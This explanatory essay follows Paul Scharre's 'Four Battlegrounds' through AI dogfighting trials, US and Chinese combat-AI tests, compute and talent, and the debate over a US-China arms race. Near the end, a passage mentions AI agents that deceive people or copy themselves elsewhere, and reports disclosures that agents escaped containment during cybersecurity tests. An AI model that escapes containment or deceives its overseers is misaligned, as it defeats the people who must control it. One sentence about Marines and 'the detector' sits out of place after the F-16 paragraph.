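Later tests covered some of what the 2020 contest left out. In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an agent developed by the German company Helsing, on three flights of a Gripen E fighter in exercises beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot on board when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. Long-range combat depends more on sensors and missiles than on gunnery, so it is a better test of whether the advantages Scharre describes extend beyond precise aiming.

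The US Air Force is planning for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Belfer Center's *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (2025) describes these Collaborative Combat Aircraft as semi-autonomous and argues that they will not replace human pilots any time soon. General Adrian Spain, the head of Air Combat Command, said in CBS News' *AI in the military* that he expects the service to fly 150 AI-controlled aircraft by about 2030, and perhaps as many as 1,000 later. He said that AI drones could already fly ahead of crewed aircraft and attack a complex set of targets on command, but that a human would make the life-and-death decisions.

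Pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida have been learning to fly with one such drone, the XQ-58. One of the pilots, Major Trent McMullen, told CBS News that the drone had learned some of the basics of air combat and rolls more abruptly than a human pilot would. This is a difference in flying style, which is a much smaller change than a new way of fighting.

Spain wants people kept in charge because, he said, AI "can be fooled", "can be overwhelmed" and is certain only to do something quickly, which is close to Scharre's warning. The Air Force is also modifying several ordinary F-16s to fly with AI, and this work will inform the combat-drone programme, according to the Air Force Test Center's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing*. Safety pilots will stay on board, ready to take over. McMullen said that the opponents will be real fighter pilots "trying their best to outsmart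 the AI". The Marines tested the detector in this way, but Banger had little chance to do the same with Heron's agent in five short simulated fights.

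## A small company's win and the rivalry between the United States and China

During the Industrial Revolution, countries rose or fell according to how fast they industrialised, and coal, steel and later oil became measures of national power. In a podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, Scharre said he wrote *Four Battlegrounds* to find the equivalents for AI. His answer is data, computing hardware (compute), human talent and institutions, meaning the organisations that turn the other three into useful applications. AI also depends on algorithms, but Scharre thinks they spread too quickly to give any country a lasting advantage.

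In 2023, Scharre judged that the United States was ahead but that China might overtake it on some measures within a decade. He discussed the four battlegrounds again in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

| Battleground | Scharre in 2023 | Scharre in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | China's larger population gives it no clear advantage | Probably about even |
| Compute | Commanding US lead | Large US lead, if the government enforces its chip controls |
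| Talent | Tremendous US advantage | Large US advantage, if immigration policy does not waste it |
| Institutions | Level playing field | Probably still level |

### Data and talent

China has more internet users than the United States and, according to Scharre, half of the world's billion surveillance cameras. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this advantage matters less than people think. Companies collect data from their own users, and Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion worldwide, compared with 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. Data for one task is also often useless for another. Pictures of Chinese faces do not help a system recognise other faces or train an AI pilot.

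The AlphaDogfight Trials support this last point. The agents trained in a simulator, so neither country's records of its citizens would have helped. Pope and colleagues point out that the simulator's flight model, JSBSim, is open-source. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use it too. Data may matter more for agents in real aircraft, because developers need flight recordings to correct the simulator's errors, and air forces have good reason to keep the recordings secret.

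Scharre considers talent one of the two great American strengths, along with compute. In 2023, he said that over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and that 90 per cent of those who took a doctorate there stayed. By 2025, he thought US immigration policy was squandering this advantage.

Heron's success suggests that a few skilled people can be enough for this kind of work. Such people can also change employers easily. Two of the Lockheed team, including Adrian Pope, had moved to Primordial Labs by the time their paper came out. No Chinese team took part in the trials, so the result does not show which country has the better people.

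### Aircraft carriers and compliance officers

Scharre's main example of the importance of institutions is naval aviation. Americans invented the aeroplane, but he argues that this gave their country no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, when all the great powers had aircraft. The advantage came from working out how to use them. The United States and Japan learned to fight with aircraft carriers. Britain had the same technology but fell behind because of bureaucratic and cultural squabbles within its armed forces.

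Scharre worries that the Pentagon will repeat Britain's mistake. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he described Heron as a "previously unheard of company" that had started early with machine learning and beat Lockheed Martin. Small companies like this struggle with the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Scharre spoke to a start-up that was among the first to use deep learning to identify objects in radar images. One of its first hires had to be a compliance officer, and it eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, a large contractor that could handle the paperwork. There is no evidence that purchasing rules also drove Heron's sale to Shield AI in 2021.

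The rules matter more now that the Pentagon depends on technology invented elsewhere. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that the Defense Department's share of global research and development spending had fallen from 36 per cent in 1960 to 3 per cent. The department has set up offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit to bring in commercial technology, and China has created a similar group in Shenzhen.

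The trials are only modest evidence for this argument. Lockheed finished ahead of six other teams, and its loss to Heron may have been largely due to how Lockheed had prepared for the scoring rule. A small company can evidently compete with a much larger one, but one final does not show that small companies generally build better agents. The contest also did not test whether an air force can work out what to do with the winner's software, which is the issue in the carrier example.

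Pilots may also resist software that would replace them. When James Lindsay, the Council's interviewer, suggested that such software would go against the Air Force's culture, Scharre agreed. He said that naval aviators, whose predecessors had gained so much from the carrier, had been "very effective in strangling the development of drones" in the US Navy.

### Training an agent on eight graphics chips

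In 2023, Scharre described compute as a huge vulnerability for China, which imported more than $400 billion of chips a year and made none of the most advanced ones. Taiwan made 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, using American technology. In October 2022, the Biden administration used this dependence to cut China off from the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Together, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands also controlled 90 per cent of the market for chip-making equipment. Scharre argued that without advanced chips China could not compete in the most advanced AI.

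Training a dogfighting agent takes much less computing power. Pope and colleagues report that one training run used a single Amazon cloud machine with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each of the agent's three flying policies took up to a month to train, and the selector that switched between them took up to a week. The finished agent therefore took at most about 18,600 GPU-hours to train (8 GPUs for 97 days), not counting earlier versions and failed experiments.

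By comparison, Scharre said that models like ChatGPT use thousands of GPUs for weeks at a time. Even 2,000 GPUs running for two weeks would amount to 672,000 GPU-hours, or 36 times as much. More powerful GPUs would probably not have sped up Lockheed's training much, because the bottleneck was the machine's ordinary processors, which ran the flight simulation.

Judging by these figures, limits on advanced chips would probably do little to stop a country from building an agent like Lockheed's. Scharre does not draw this inference in the Council on Foreign Relations interview. His case for controls there concerns very large models, and even so he had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves" and was happier with the limits on chip-making tools. The inference may hold only for simple dogfights. An agent that coordinates many aircraft using unreliable sensors could need far more computing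 power, as could the AI command and control that Scharre expects to transform war.

### Chinese pilots against AI

Chinese researchers have also built dogfighting agents. In June 2021, the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), reported that pilots were losing to an AI opponent in simulators. Tate's *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training* describes one of them, Fang Guoyu, who had won an air combat contest. He could beat the AI at first, but found it harder as the system learned. He once won narrowly with a carefully planned tactic, and the AI used the same tactic to beat him in the next session.

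That last detail comes from The War Zone's *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*, which warns that the whole story comes from state-controlled media and that nobody outside knows how widely the air force uses the system. The article also calls the military press's decision to publicise a top pilot's defeats interesting. The account is plausible, since Heron's agent had done something similar the year before, but it is weak evidence of how good the Chinese system was.

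A flight test that Chinese researchers published on 27 February 2023 is better evidence. The South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small drones, one flown by an onboard AI and the other by a person on the ground. The human made the first move, but the AI got behind the human's drone and stayed there. The human then dived to lure the AI into the ground, and later slowed and turned suddenly to make it overshoot. Neither worked, and the team ended the fight after about 90 seconds.

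The team came from the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Centre, a PLA institute, and published its paper in a peer-reviewed journal. The team flew the test before October 2022, at least two months before DARPA's agents first flew the X-62A. Unlike those first American flights, the test had a real opponent, but the aircraft were small drones and the report describes only one fight. The AI won in the classic way, from behind, which does not support Scharre's claim that machines fight differently.

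The Chinese drone carried an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computing module that US export controls did not cover, which let the AI make 1,000 decisions a second. The module only ran the agent, which had been trained in simulation on a large computer on the ground. But EurAsian Times' *Drones Dogfight, As China’s AI-Controlled UAV Outsmarts, Outflanks Human-Operated UAV* reports the team's claim that it matched Heron's simulated wins within a year, using a fraction of the computing resources. If that is true, compute was not much of an obstacle.

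More recent Chinese papers deal with weaknesses that the AlphaDogfight Trials did not test. *Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work at the same institute, studies drones with incomplete information about their opponent. *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning*, which lists a PLA unit among its authors' affiliations, points out that existing methods often generalise poorly. Scharre similarly warns that AI agents are brittle.

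Human pilots on the ground fly the "virtual" fighters described in *PLA Air Force pilots fly virtual fighters, join real-world counterparts in training* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times about exercises that combine virtual and real aircraft. A Chinese military expert told the newspaper that data from such exercises could help develop AI pilots, so the flight records that simulators cannot replace may become a real advantage. China also showed air-superiority drones at a parade in September 2025, but a parade does not reveal how well they fight.

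### Adoption and the arms race

By October 2025, Scharre was describing the rivalry as an "adoption competition". He argued that the US and Chinese militaries have access to roughly the same AI. American laboratories may be 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten, so a one-year lead in research "means nothing". He thought the competition depended on which military learns to use AI well, and that it was unclear who had the advantage.

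He also said the rivalry was clearly not an arms race. Scholars use that term for unusually high defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg had estimated that AI took only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and Scharre said this was "not even a priority."

The estimate is good evidence that the Pentagon's spending did not match its talk, but it does not settle whether there is an arms race. It was already a couple of years old, covered only the American side, and gave the level of spending at one moment. An arms race depends on how each side's spending responds to the other's, and a budget can grow quickly from 1 per cent.

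The Pentagon has since adopted the term "arms race." Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, examines a memorandum of 9 January 2026 in which the Secretary of Defense ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. Singh objects that the memo treats "the AI arms race" as a settled fact. But the phrase appears in an order to build systems whose components the military can replace at commercial speed, which is an attempt to fix slow adoption, the problem Scharre considers decisive.

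### The pressure for speed

Scharre does fear a race in which each military speeds up its decisions to keep pace with the other. He quotes Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

In the book extract *Hyperwar*, Scharre writes that superhuman reaction times give AI a "gunslinger advantage", so militaries will automate shooting wherever a split second decides who survives. They may then use swarms, large groups of drones that move independently but cooperate. Human commanders can direct only a few units at once, which is why armies have layers of command, but an AI system might coordinate thousands. People would set the swarm's goals and leave the fighting to machines.

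If both sides did this, the fighting could become too fast for people to follow. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College calls this point a "singularity", at which people would have to hand most decisions to machines. Scharre worries that people would then be unable to control escalation or end a war when they wanted to. He considers this unlikely in the near or medium term.

Scharre draws a comparison with stock markets, where trading algorithms react in milliseconds and have caused sudden "flash crashes". Exchanges now use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. In a "flash war", no one would have the authority to halt both sides. Scharre suggests that militaries should build limits into their own systems, so that a person has to act before the fighting can go beyond a certain point. But each limit slows the system down, and the fear of being slower is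 what drives the race.

Heron's agent, which fought without human input, is a good example of the gunslinger advantage. Navies have accepted similar automation since the 1980s in ship defences that can shoot down missiles when people would be too slow. The later steps in the argument, from fast shooting to swarms and then to wars that nobody can stop, need other evidence, because a duel between two aircraft involves no escalation.

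China may also not hurry to remove people from decisions. The current and former Chinese officers Scharre has spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted humans to supervise it, though he has often heard in Washington that an authoritarian government will automate more readily because it does not trust its people. He worries more that the PLA, feeling behind, will deploy systems before testing them properly.

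Scharre thinks a collision between autonomous boats or drones in the South China Sea could set off a political crisis, though he doubts that it would cause a war by itself. He proposes an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave near each other, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

### Critics of the book and of the race

*Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the book thoughtful and competent but intensely frustrating. One of its complaints is that the title seems odd, because data, compute, talent and institutions are resources rather than battlegrounds. The word suits chips and researchers, which the two countries compete for, better than institutions, which each country has to improve at home.

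The reviewer also doubts that the race is close. In 2023 the reviewer saw few signs that China could match American research on the most general AI systems, and thought this mattered more than who was better at using existing technology. Scharre does not appear to have answered the review, but his 2025 argument about adoption amounts to a reply. Which of them is right depends largely on how slowly militaries adopt AI. A small lead in research is worth little if the US military takes five to ten years to adopt new AI, but becomes valuable if the military cuts that delay to a year or two.

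The reviewer complained that Scharre treated AI only as a tool of war for the foreseeable future, and quoted the book as saying that "We needn't fear robots rising up", at least not soon. Later events have supported the reviewer on the pace of AI and make that reassurance look dated, though they fall short of an uprising. By October 2025, Scharre was telling 80,000 Hours that laboratories should guard against AI agents that deceive people or copy themselves elsewhere. CNAS, his think tank, has since reported that four leading AI companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

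The reviewer's harshest charge is that Scharre is steering the United States towards war with China. The evidence offered is that about a quarter of the book describes Chinese repression, with little explanation of how this bears on the future of war. The complaint about relevance may be fair, but the charge is overstated. Scharre recommended to the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States admit more skilled immigrants and keep its lead in chip technology, and his proposed agreement on autonomous systems is meant to keep crises from getting worse. The reviewer also acknowledges that Scharre denies there is an arms race.

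Other writers have since criticised the idea of a race without discussing the book. In *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles than the United States. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in January 2025 to the reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and argue that preoccupation with who is winning keeps people from asking basic questions.

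Vagle's argument counts against Scharre's 2023 suggestion that China might soon overtake the United States. Scharre's later view is more plausible. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress. If so, comparing the two countries' best models is a poor way to predict which will make better use of AI.

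The two governments are also talking to each other about AI. Liu and Widder wrote in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to continue their discussions at a summit in Shenzhen. Daniel Remler, writing for CNAS, argues that the United States should treat these talks as part of the competition if it wants to keep its lead and make progress on safety. The talks would be an obvious place to negotiate the agreement on autonomous systems that Scharre has proposed.
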